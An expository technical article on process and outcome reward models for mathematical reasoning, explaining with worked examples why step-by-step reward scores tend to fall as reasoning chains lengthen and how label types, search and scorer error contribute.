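# Reward over-optimisation and the fall of reward scores along a reasoning chain

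## Reward models, reasoning chains and search

A reward model is trained to estimate the quality of a piece of text as a number. Developers use these scores to choose among a language model's answers and as a training signal for language models. When a language model solves a problem in written steps, a reward model can score the unfinished solution after each step, and these scores often fall as the solution gets longer. The fall can partly reflect a solution that is going wrong, but it can also come from errors in the reward model or from over-optimisation, which means optimising an imperfect score past the point where the quality it stands for stops rising.

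### Chains, steps and prefixes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program draws one, and the calculation runs again on the lengthened text. When asked to solve a maths problem and show the working, the model writes a reasoning chain, which is a sequence of steps that ends in an answer. The prefix $h_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t)$ is the question $x$ plus the first $t$ steps, $y_1, \ldots, y_t$. The policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over the next step, and it draws that step from $\pi(y_{t+1} \mid h_t)$.

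The definition of a reasoning step is a convention. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) count anything from a single token to a long passage as a step, provided it moves the solution forward. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that line breaks are seldom decision points, because the policy's confidence is particularly high there. They divide the chain wherever the policy gave the sampled token an unusually low probability, using a threshold that marks 2% of tokens. These divisions tend to fall inside formulas or where the final answer is settled. The definition affects any per-step measurement. A chain whose score drops by 0.2 overall loses an average of 0.04 per step if it is divided into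 five steps, and 0.01 if it is divided into twenty.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from finished solutions. Its developers sample solutions from the policy, check each final answer against the known one, and set a label $z = 1$ if the two match and $z = 0$ otherwise. The ORM outputs a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

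$$-\left[z \log r + (1-z)\log(1-r)\right],$$

which is smallest on average when $r$ equals the true chance of a correct answer. This takes no human labour where answers are easy to check. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets a 1 all the same.

A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step. The loss has the same form, with one term per step, so every step in the training data needs its own label. If a ten-step solution fails, an ORM's training label shows only that it failed, while a PRM's labels also show where. Lightman and colleagues point out that on hard problems most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information.

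The two types overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the final outcome at every token, so an ORM of this type produces scores partway through a chain, although they used only the prediction at the last token. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes at least one search system that uses an ORM to score steps.

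PRMs have a better record than ORMs at picking the best finished solution to hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the survey lists 78.2% for the PRM of Lightman and colleagues and 72.4% for their ORM, with each choosing from 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. The two models' training sets differed in size and make-up, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment in which the reward models learned from identical solutions. The gap nearly disappears on easier grade-school problems, where Liu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with final-answer error rates of 14.1% for the PRM and 14.8% for the ORM.

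### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to label reasoning steps is to ask people to do it. For PRM800K, the dataset OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers machine-written solutions to MATH problems, along with the correct final answer but no reference solution. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the data, labelling ended at the first negative step, so any later steps have no labels.

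Stopping there keeps the cost down. It also avoids having to decide what "correct" means for the steps after an error, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes is unclear. For example, a later step may subtract correctly but start from a wrong number. The paper therefore reduces the human label for a whole chain to one integer, the position of the first wrong step, or $T+1$ if all $T$ steps are correct.

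The solutions in PRM800K are an unusual sample. To get more from each hour of labelling, the team mostly chose solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that had a wrong final answer. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions ended correctly.

The alternative to human labour is the rollout, a chain completed from a given prefix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they measure that potential by trying. They cut a solution after step $t$, have a language model they call the completer finish it $N$ times, and compare the resulting answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed,

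$$\text{soft}(h_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

and the hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 if none does. With $N = 8$ they labelled around 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their main PRM on hard labels, for convenience: two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential", fit into an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

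Soft and hard labels can differ widely for the same prefix. If each of $N$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the soft label averages $p$, while the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With eight rollouts, that probability is 57% for $p = 0.1$ and 94% for $p = 0.3$. A prefix from which the completer usually fails will therefore often get the same hard label as one from which it nearly always succeeds. Both labels also depend on the completer, since a stronger one would succeed from more prefixes.

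An arithmetic example in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) can be used to compare human and automatic labels for a reasoning step. The problem sets $x = 51{,}290$ and $y = 90{,}718$ and asks for $3x$, $2y$ and their sum. The chain gives $3x = 153{,}770$, then $2y = 181{,}436$, then a total of 335,206. The first product should be 153,870, and the other two lines are right given the first. A human labeller would mark the first line negative and stop. The paper's procedure cuts the chain after each line and samples ten completions from Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of the ten completions sampled after the first line recompute $3x$ and reach the true total of 335,306. That line then gets a soft label of 0.2 and a hard label of 1, while the human label is 0.

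Liu and colleagues divide PRMs in the same way, by whether their labels measure a step's value towards the final answer or its correctness, and note that some recent models have a separate output for each. A falling score would mean something different in each case. Other recent methods train without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge model that writes out its reasoning, labels each step itself and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The judge is rewarded only for the final prediction, on the theory that it will predict the outcome correctly more often if it assesses the steps well.

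### Selecting and searching

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a scorer. It samples $N$ finished chains independently from the policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. With a PRM, it also needs an aggregation rule to combine the step scores into one score for the chain. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, and Wang and colleagues take the minimum. Other systems use the last score or the mean.

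Beam search applies the scorer while the chains are still growing. It has a width $b$, the number of prefixes it keeps.

1. Sample several first steps, score the resulting prefixes, and keep the best $b$.
2. Sample a few next steps for each kept prefix, score all the lengthened prefixes together, and again keep the best $b$.
3. Repeat until the kept chains have reached an answer, then return the one with the highest score.

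Beam search does not return to a prefix once it has discarded it. Here the search works on reasoning steps, and the reward model provides the ranking. An older method of the same name chooses individual tokens by their probability, and Besta and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

Best-first search keeps a list of every prefix it has scored but not yet extended. At each step it takes the highest-scoring prefix, whatever its length, samples next steps for it, and adds the new prefixes to the list with their scores. It stops when the highest-scoring entry is a finished chain. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, A\* search, which ranks a prefix by $f = g + h$, where $g$ reflects the path so far and $h$ estimates the remaining cost, and extends the prefix with the lowest total. Unlike beam search as set out above, which compares prefixes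 with the same number of steps, best-first search can compare a two-step prefix with a nine-step one, so a general tendency of scores to fall with length affects it directly.

Take the problem $6 \times (14 + 9) - 20$, whose answer is 118, and a beam of width two. The scores are invented.

| Round | Prefix extended | New step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | question | A: 14 + 9 = 23 | 0.90 | yes |
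| 1 | question | B: 6 × 14 = 84 and 6 × 9 = 54 | 0.84 | yes |
| 1 | question | C: 6 × 14 + 9 = 93 | 0.35 | no |
| 1 | question | D: 14 + 9 = 22 | 0.22 | no |
| 2 | A | A1: 6 × 23 = 138 | 0.86 | yes |
| 2 | A | A2: 6 × 23 = 128 | 0.41 | no |
| 2 | B | B1: 84 + 54 = 138 | 0.82 | yes |
| 2 | B | B2: 84 + 54 = 148 | 0.30 | no |
| 3 | A1 | 138 − 20 = 118 | 0.80 | returned |
| 3 | A1 | 138 − 20 = 108 | 0.25 | no |
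| 3 | B1 | 138 − 20 = 118 | 0.78 | no |
| 3 | B1 | 20 − 138 = −118 | 0.15 | no |

The winning chain contains no error, yet its score falls from 0.90 to 0.86 to 0.80 as steps are added. This doesn't affect beam search, which compares chains of equal length in each round. Best-first search on the same numbers would extend A and then A1, and reach the correct finished chain at 0.80. B, a single step left over from the first round, would then have the highest score at 0.84, so the search would extend B and B1 before accepting the finished chain.

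### Step scores in 2026

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, which covers work into 2026, step scores are now used to rerank finished answers, guide search, filter machine-written training data, and provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The case for them is firmer in reranking and search than in reinforcement learning, where the survey describes the need for PRMs as still under debate. Many reasoning models learn from checkable final answers instead. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and rewards a pass. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, call this a standard way to improve reasoning and weigh the benefit of step rewards against the tokens they use.

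On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their step rewards from fresh rollouts beat final-answer rewards by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of training updates. But the rollouts made up 91% of the generated tokens. With equal tokens, the step rewards finished 14.3 points behind, and with equal training time, 7.8 points behind. This is strong evidence against sampling rollouts throughout training, at least for small models. It is much weaker evidence against a PRM that a developer trains once and reuses. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with their PRM raised Mistral-7B's MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with an ORM.

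### What drift is

Write $s(h_t)$ for the score of the prefix after $t$ steps. Drift is the expected change in that score over the next step, given the prefix and the way it was selected:

$$d(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, s(h_{t+1}) - s(h_t) \mid h_t, \sigma \,\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the selection rule, which covers both how the prefix was selected and how the next step is chosen. The definition includes the rule because it can change the drift a great deal. In the worked example, suppose that A1 and A2 are the only possible continuations of A and that the policy is equally likely to write either. Under plain sampling the expected next score is 0.635, so the drift at A is −0.265. A search that samples both and keeps the better one moves from 0.90 to 0.86, a drift of −0.04 with the same policy, scorer and prefix.

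Drift measures how a score changes from step to step, regardless of how high the score is. A scorer that returns 0.3 after every step has no drift, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 over five steps has an average drift of −0.02 per step, even though its scores remain high.

Noise is easier to mistake for drift. If scores scatter at random around a constant 0.7, about half the changes are negative and many individual chains end lower than they began. The average change over a large number of chains is still zero, provided no search selected the chains by score. A single falling chain, such as the one in the table, is therefore no evidence of drift.

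Step scores can also vary because the steps differ in difficulty. A PRM that rates only the newest step might give 0.97 to a setup line, 0.70 to a messy multiplication and 0.98 to the easy subtraction after it. The score dips because multiplication is error-prone, and its recovery does not mean that an earlier error has been fixed. Drift concerns a score for the whole chain, so an aggregation rule has to combine these separate step scores before drift can be assessed. The choice of rule also affects the trend. Multiplying the scores gives running values of 0.97, 0.68 and 0.67, and a running product of scores between 0 and 1 can never rise.

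## What a score on an unfinished chain estimates, and whether it should fall

A falling score indicates a fault only if the quantity it estimates should have stayed level. That quantity, the scorer's target, depends on whether the training labels are soft, hard or human. A perfect scorer would return the exact value of its target for every prefix. With soft labels, the target is the chance of success, and a perfect scorer's scores would neither rise nor fall on average over ordinary sampled chains. With hard or human labels, even a perfect scorer's scores would fall on average.

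### Success probability

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the steps so far. With $z = 1$ for a correct final answer, as before, the success probability is

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(z = 1 \mid h_t,\ \pi \text{ writes the remaining steps}).$$

The definition includes the policy $\pi$. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the expected result depends on both the prefix and the policy that writes the continuation.

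To find the drift, consider the possible next steps. The policy writes step $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid h_t)$, and the chain then has success probability $V(h_t, y)$. By the law of total expectation, the chance of success now is the average of these later chances, weighted by how likely each step is:

$$V(h_t) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid h_t)\, V(h_t, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t\right].$$

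The right-hand side is the expected value after the next step, so the expected change is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The property holds however error-prone the policy is, because the risk of a slip on the next step has already lowered $V(h_t)$, and a clean step raises the value by enough to balance the falls on average.

Soft labels have $V(h_t)$ as their target. An ORM that learns to predict the chain's outcome at every token, like the one Lightman and colleagues trained, has the same target, because the outcomes of the training chains that share the prefix $h_t$ average $V(h_t)$.

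Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, also show that the expected squared changes in the value over a whole chain add up to $V(x)(1-V(x))$, where $V(x)$ is the success probability before the first step. This is because the changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome. For a problem that starts at 0.6, the total is 0.24, however many steps the chain has. If 20 steps shared that total evenly, the typical change would be about 0.11 per step. If a scorer's squared changes add up to much more than this total on sampled chains, its scores are moving more than the success probability does.

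A value close to 0 or 1 is unlikely to change much, and a value of exactly 0 stays at 0. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, apply the same mathematics to robot control. Once a robot has dropped an object and can no longer finish in time, its success probability is zero whatever it does next, and they argue that training should stop penalising its actions from that point.

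The zero-drift result requires that the chains be written by the same policy used to define $V$. Suppose a strong completer supplied the soft labels, but a weaker policy writes the chains. After some prefix, a good next step leaves the completer with a 0.8 chance of success and a poor one leaves it with 0.2. The completer takes the good step 90% of the time, so the correct score now is 0.74. The weaker policy takes it only 70% of the time, so the average score after its next step is 0.62. Even if the scorer estimates the completer's chances perfectly, the score therefore falls by 0.12 on average, and it will keep falling wherever the weaker policy makes worse choices. If a stronger policy wrote the chains, the scores would rise. Selecting steps by score also causes drift, because a search that uses a perfect scorer to keep the better of two sampled steps raises $V$ on average.

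### Chains that fail and chains that succeed

The zero average combines two opposite trends. For example, a policy might answer a problem in two steps, with a 0.6 probability of success at the start. The first step is equally likely to raise that probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3, and the second step gives the answer. The expected numbers for 100 chains are as follows.

| Value after step 1 | All chains | End correct | End wrong |
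|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The mean score over all 100 chains stays at 0.6. It rises from 0.6 to 0.75 to 1 among the 60 chains that succeed, and falls from 0.6 to 0.375 to 0 among the 40 that fail.

This holds for any problem where the next step carries some information about the outcome. Successful chains pass through a next prefix in proportion to its value $V(h_{t+1})$, and failing chains in proportion to $1 - V(h_{t+1})$. Averaging with those weights gives

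$$\mathbb{E}[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, z=1] = V(h_t) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{V(h_t)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, z=0] = V(h_t) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{1 - V(h_t)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of $V(h_{t+1})$ given $h_t$. In the example it is 0.09, which gives 0.75 and 0.375 as in the table.

Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove a more general version. If an event is true, new evidence of any form raises a well-informed observer's probability for it on average. A companion paper with the same main title (2022) covers a series of observations, where the expected probability of the truth never goes down from one observation to the next. The same result applies to failure, so among failing chains the probability of failure rises on average and $V$ falls.

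The fall among failing chains is $V/(1-V)$ times the rise among successful ones, which is 1.5 times at $V = 0.6$ and nine times at $V = 0.9$. A plot of failed attempts at easy problems will therefore show steep falls even with a perfect scorer. The trend across a mixed sample also depends on its share of correct solutions. If a researcher picked chains from the two-step problem by outcome alone to match the 13.2% share in PRM800K's second phase, a perfect scorer's mean score would start at 0.6, fall to 0.42 after one step and end at 0.13.

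Sorting the chains more finely can reverse the trend. Hart and Rinott give an example in which an event has a probability of 0.667 and can happen in two ways. Given that the event happens, its expected probability after the evidence rises to 0.685, but given that it happens in one particular way, the expected probability falls to 0.657. The equivalent for reasoning chains would be a set of solutions that all went wrong and then recovered, whose values drop at the mistake even though they all succeed.

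### Viability and hard labels

A prefix is viable if at least one continuation reaches a correct answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) uses viability as the value of a prefix and treats the PRM's score as an estimate of the chance that the prefix is viable. A chain can lose viability but never regain it, because if a longer prefix can be continued to a correct answer, so can every shorter prefix it extends. Across a set of sampled chains, the share that is still viable can therefore only hold steady or fall as the chains grow.

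Taken literally, viability is of little use to a search. After nearly any mistake, the policy could write that the last step was wrong, start again and solve the problem, so nearly every prefix is viable until the chain commits to an answer. Cinquin and colleagues exclude such recoveries by rewarding only chains whose intermediate steps are all valid. Hard labels instead limit the number of attempts.

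With $K$ rollouts per prefix, the formula from the previous section gives a mean hard label of

$$H(V) = 1 - (1 - V)^K,$$

and a perfect scorer of hard labels returns this number. The curve is concave: it climbs steeply at first and then flattens out. With $K = 8$ and $V = 0.5$, the mean label is 0.996. Suppose the next step settles the matter, taking $V$ to 1 or to 0 with equal chance. The label is then 1 or 0, and its mean drops to 0.5, though the average of $V$ has not moved. Going from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.004 to the mean label, while going from 0.5 to 0 removes all 0.996.

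The general result follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(V(h_{t+1})) \mid h_t\right] \;\le\; H\!\left(\mathbb{E}[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t]\right) = H(V(h_t)).$$

The last equality is the martingale result, so the argument assumes that the completer and the policy are the same model.

The average score from a perfect scorer of hard labels can stay near 1 for most of a chain and then drop sharply close to the end. In the two-step problem, the mean hard label is 0.999 at the start, 0.971 after the first step and 0.6 at the final answer, where the label is the outcome itself.

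Using more rollouts pushes the early labels even closer to 1. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) solves the formula for the number of samples needed to reach a given chance of at least one success. At $V = 0.3$, nine samples are enough for a 95% chance. The example uses eight rollouts, as Math-Shepherd does. Liu and colleagues also used eight, with hard labels, for *AdaptiveStep*.

Li and Li (2024) note in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* that training sets usually mark every step after the first wrong one as wrong. The label then never returns to 1, even if rollouts from a later prefix would succeed.

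Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that hard labels overestimate the expected outcome, and that soft labels underestimate it because a weak policy may fail to find solutions that exist. The criticism of hard labels is right, for the reasons above. The criticism of soft labels applies only if the target is the success rate of some better policy. As an estimate of the completer's own success rate, the soft label is noisy but correct on average. With 16 rollouts and $V = 0.5$, the measured fraction has a standard deviation of 0.125. This noise averages out over many prefixes and creates no drift, but the upward bias of hard labels remains.

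### Correct-so-far probability

Human labels that stop at the first mistake measure whether the prefix is still error-free. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) label whole prefixes this way in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, and by their definition any extension of a faulty prefix is also faulty. If the policy makes a mistake in 5% of steps, the chance that a chain is still error-free after $t$ steps is $0.95^t$, or about 0.36 after 20 steps.

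The per-step error rate can be higher in labelled data. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, found errors in 129 of 1,152 human-labelled steps from PRM800K, or 11.2%. At a constant rate of 11.2%, the probability that every step so far is correct would be 0.39 after eight steps and 0.09 after twenty. PRM800K deliberately over-represents solutions with wrong answers, so the policy's ordinary error rate was probably lower.

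The probability that a chain is correct so far can fall while the probability that it will succeed stays level. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each step goes wrong with probability 0.05, any error makes the final answer wrong, and a chain with no errors always gives the right answer.

| Steps written | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chains with no error yet | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
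| Success probability of those chains | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Mean success probability, all chains | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The share of error-free chains shrinks, but each of those chains has fewer steps left in which to fail, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this example, the average score from a perfect scorer of success probability does not fall, even though errors accumulate.

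The two targets differ further when a chain can recover from a mistake. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tracks the probability that a chain is in a good or a bad state after each step, and allows a chain to move from bad back to good. A correct answer can then follow either from valid reasoning throughout or from a mistake that a later step repaired. A repaired chain can have a high success probability and a correct-so-far probability of zero.

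Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a scorer with a one-way target. Their model predicts $h(k)$, the chance that step $k$ is where the chain first enters a wrong state, given that all earlier steps were fine. The score after $t$ steps is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \left(1 - h(k)\right).$$

Every factor is at most 1, so this score cannot rise as a chain grows. Zhang and colleagues describe $\log S(t)$ as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. That is right at the last step, but at earlier steps $S(t)$ does not account for later mistakes. It starts at 1 for every question, however hard. In the 20-step example, the correct value of $S(10)$ averages 0.60, while the mean success probability is 0.36.

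The product form is also stricter than the target requires, because it never lets the score rise. Suppose a scorer gives step 3 only a moderate probability of being right, and substituting the result back into the equation at step 6 shows that it works. The probability that the chain is correct so far should then go up. Zhang and colleagues' formula can't reflect this, because the factor for step 3 depends only on the text up to step 3.

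If a scorer's final value matches the outcome on average, its average total fall is the average starting score minus the policy's accuracy. A perfect scorer of success probability starts at the policy's accuracy on average, so its average score doesn't fall. A correct-so-far scorer starts at 1 and must fall by 0.64 on average on chains like those in the table. The mean hard label for the two-step problem starts at 0.999 and must fall by 0.399. A scorer that gives 0.95 to opening steps on problems the policy solves 60% of the time is either estimating something other than success probability or overestimating it.

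### Correct steps and wrong steps

Li and Li's main theorem is that the success probability rises with each further correct step and falls with each further wrong one. This is consistent with the martingale result, which averages over everything the policy might write next, whereas Li and Li average over correct and wrong steps separately. In the 20-step example, a correct first step raises the success probability from 0.358 to 0.377, and a wrong one drops it to 0. The rise of 0.019 happens 95% of the time and the fall of 0.358 happens 5% of the time, so the average change is zero.

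Li and Li use the law of total expectation in their proof to write the present value as a weighted average of the value after a correct step and the value after a wrong one. They assume that success is more likely from a correct prefix, so the value after a correct step must be above that average.

The theorem is less reliable for individual steps. It treats correct steps as interchangeable, but a valid step can lead to a much longer calculation, and steps of the kind PRM800K's labellers marked neutral can lower the chance of success. The theorem also concerns an ideal policy, so Li and Li tested it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a stand-in, sampling 32 completions after each step of 256 solutions. Their results support the theorem as a statement about averages. The average measured success rate rose over successive correct steps and was generally above 0.5. After wrong steps it was generally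 below 0.15, and later wrong steps mostly had lower rates than earlier ones.

One of Li and Li's examples shows the difference between success probability and correctness so far. A model tries to solve $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, whose only solution is 5. The first three steps are right. An ordinary PRM that classifies steps as correct or incorrect scored them 0.916, 0.882 and 0.848, and Li and Li's own model scored them 0.424, 0.487 and 0.482. The fourth step contains a sign error, and the scores fell to 0.628 and 0.004. Two steps later the chain factorises its faulty quadratic, $x^2 - 10x + 5$, as $(x-5)(x-1)$. This is a second mistake, but these happen to be the factors of the correct quadratic, $x^2 - 6x + 5$. The chain could now reach the right answer by putting $x = 1$ back into the original equation and ruling it out. The success probability has therefore plausibly gone up, although the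 prefix still contains an error. Both models lowered their scores again at that step, to 0.489 and 0.002, as a correct-so-far score would. The chain's final answer was "5 and 1", which is wrong.

Li and Li define their value as the logit of the success probability, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, and the zero-drift result doesn't hold on that scale. In the two-step problem, the logit rises from 0.41 to an average of 0.68 after the first step, while the logarithm of $V$ falls from −0.51 to an average of −0.65. The probability starts at 0.6 and still averages 0.6 after the step. Anyone measuring drift therefore needs to know whether a model outputs a probability, a logit or a logarithm.

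### Implicit rewards

Yuan and colleagues obtain step scores without step labels by comparing two language models. They start from a reference model and tune a copy of it on finished solutions labelled right or wrong. The reward for a finished solution $y$ is the log ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to it,

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The score of a prefix is the same log ratio for the text so far. Each new token adds its own log ratio to the total.

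The direction of drift depends on which model writes the text. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and set $\beta = 1$.

| Next token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.470 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 |

If the reference model writes the token, A and B are equally likely and the expected change in the score is −0.223. If the tuned model writes it, the expected change is $0.8 \times 0.470 - 0.2 \times 0.916 = +0.193$. Over 20 such tokens, the score from the same scorer would fall by about 4.5 on average if the reference model writes them and rise by about 3.9 if the tuned model does.

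For any two models that differ, the score falls on average when the reference model writes the text and rises when the tuned model does. The expected change per token is $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ under the reference model and $+\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the tuned one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. If a third model writes the text, the score rises on average when that model's next-token distribution is closer in KL divergence to the tuned model's, and falls when it is closer to the reference model's.

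Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both as the reference model and as one of the three models that wrote solutions for their tests. The mathematics predicts a downward drift on that model's solutions, at least if the sampling settings don't change its probabilities much. The other solutions came from a smaller Mistral model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and for those the direction of the drift has to be measured.

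Yuan and colleagues prove that the prefix score equals

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid \text{text so far}\right],$$

and they describe this as an exact expectation of the final reward. It is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best continuations, so it is at least as high as the ordinary average. The ordinary average would have no drift under the reference model, by the argument for success probability. The exponential average starts above it and has to meet it by the end, when both equal the reward of the finished text, so it falls. For a fixed reward function, they also show that the exponential average lies between the ordinary average and the best possible outcome. It approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and the best outcome when $\beta$ is small, which places it between the targets of soft and hard labels.

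They also found that leaving out the reference model when scoring made little or no difference to best-of-N accuracy. The score is then $\beta$ times the log-probability of the text under the tuned model. No token has a probability above 1, so this score can only fall as the text gets longer, whatever the text contains.

### Value, bias and noise

Real scorers also miss their targets. Take the success probability under the policy that writes the chain as the standard, and split the score into three parts:

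$$s(h_t) = V(h_t) + b(h_t) + \varepsilon(h_t).$$

The bias $b$ is the error that similar prefixes share, such as a tendency to overrate short prefixes. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, which differs from prefix to prefix and averages zero over similar ones. A typical PRM returns the same number every time it scores the same text, so noise here means variation between prefixes. The change over one step splits in the same way:

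$$s(h_{t+1}) - s(h_t) = \underbrace{V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)}_{\text{change in value}} + \underbrace{b(h_{t+1}) - b(h_t)}_{\text{change in bias}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon(h_{t+1}) - \varepsilon(h_t)}_{\text{change in noise}}.$$

On chains that the policy samples without any selection, the changes in value and noise both average zero, so any average drift in the score is a change in bias. Some of that bias can come from the labels. A scorer that perfectly predicts eight-rollout hard labels overestimates the success probability by 0.496 at $V = 0.5$ and matches it once the answer is settled, so its bias shrinks and its average score falls as the chain goes on.

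Bias and noise can both be large in a reward model that learns only from finished responses. Nikulkov trained models to pick the better of two responses using only the score at the last token. The 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 90.3% of the time from complete responses but 52.0% from the first half of each, which is close to guessing. The first halves contained usable information, since a model of the same size that also learned to predict its own final score from each prefix reached 74.3% from them. Without that training, nothing ties a partial response's score to the probability of success or any other target, and it could drift up or down.

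Choosing the prefix with the higher score favors positive noise, so the score tends to fall at the next step even if value and bias stay the same. Suppose a search compares two prefixes that both have $V = 0.6$ and no bias, and that the noise in each score is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. At least one score is 0.7 three times out of four, so the winner's score averages 0.65. If the policy then writes one more step and the noise in the new score is unrelated to the old noise, the average returns to 0.60, a drop of 0.05. In practice the longer prefix contains the text of the shorter one, so some of the noise probably carries over. The drop is then smaller at first and may spread over several steps.

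Researchers can measure the change in value directly by running fresh rollouts from both prefixes. With 16 rollouts at $V = 0.5$, each value estimate has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the result for a single chain is too imprecise to be much use. Averaging over 400 chains reduces the rollout error in the change to about 0.009. Comparing selected chains with unselected ones then helps to separate a loss of selected noise from a change in bias, because only the selected chains start with surplus noise.

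## How scores move in measured chains, and how much error accumulation explains

In real chains, scores often fall as the step number rises. How they fall depends on the scorer, whether the chain ends correctly, and which chains are averaged. The most intuitive explanation, that errors build up along the chain, can account for the fall only under certain conditions.

### Measured scores

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) plotted the average score at each step number for two PRMs in *TDRM*. ScalarPRM learned from hard labels, as is usual. TDRM, their own model, learned partly from its own scores for later steps. Both trained on Mistral-PRM-Data, a public set of maths solutions with a label for every step. The plotted chains probably come from the same set, since one plot is titled a training reward distribution.

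Both averages fall and then rise as the step number increases, before dropping sharply at very high step numbers. TDRM's curve is flatter. When Zhang and colleagues separated the chains by whether the final answer was right, the average kept falling among chains with wrong answers, but fell and then rose among chains with right ones.

The average score from a perfect scorer of success probability would also fall among the wrong chains. Over a fixed set of successful chains, that average can only rise, so it would not form a U, but the average from a perfect scorer of hard labels can. In the two-step problem from the previous section, the mean eight-rollout label among successful chains goes from 0.999 to 0.986 to 1, because a quarter of those chains pass through a prefix with a success probability of 0.3, where all eight rollouts fail about 6% of the time. Among failing chains, the mean label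 goes from 0.999 to 0.950 to 0. Hard labels could therefore explain the direction of both of ScalarPRM's curves, but the dip in this example is only 0.013, so a deep U would need some further cause.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and recorded which step in each response each PRM scored lowest. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM each scored the final step lowest in more than 40% of responses. If position made no difference, the figure for an eight-step response would be 12.5%. The team's own PRMs, built for Alibaba's Qwen family of language models, scored the final step lowest much less often.

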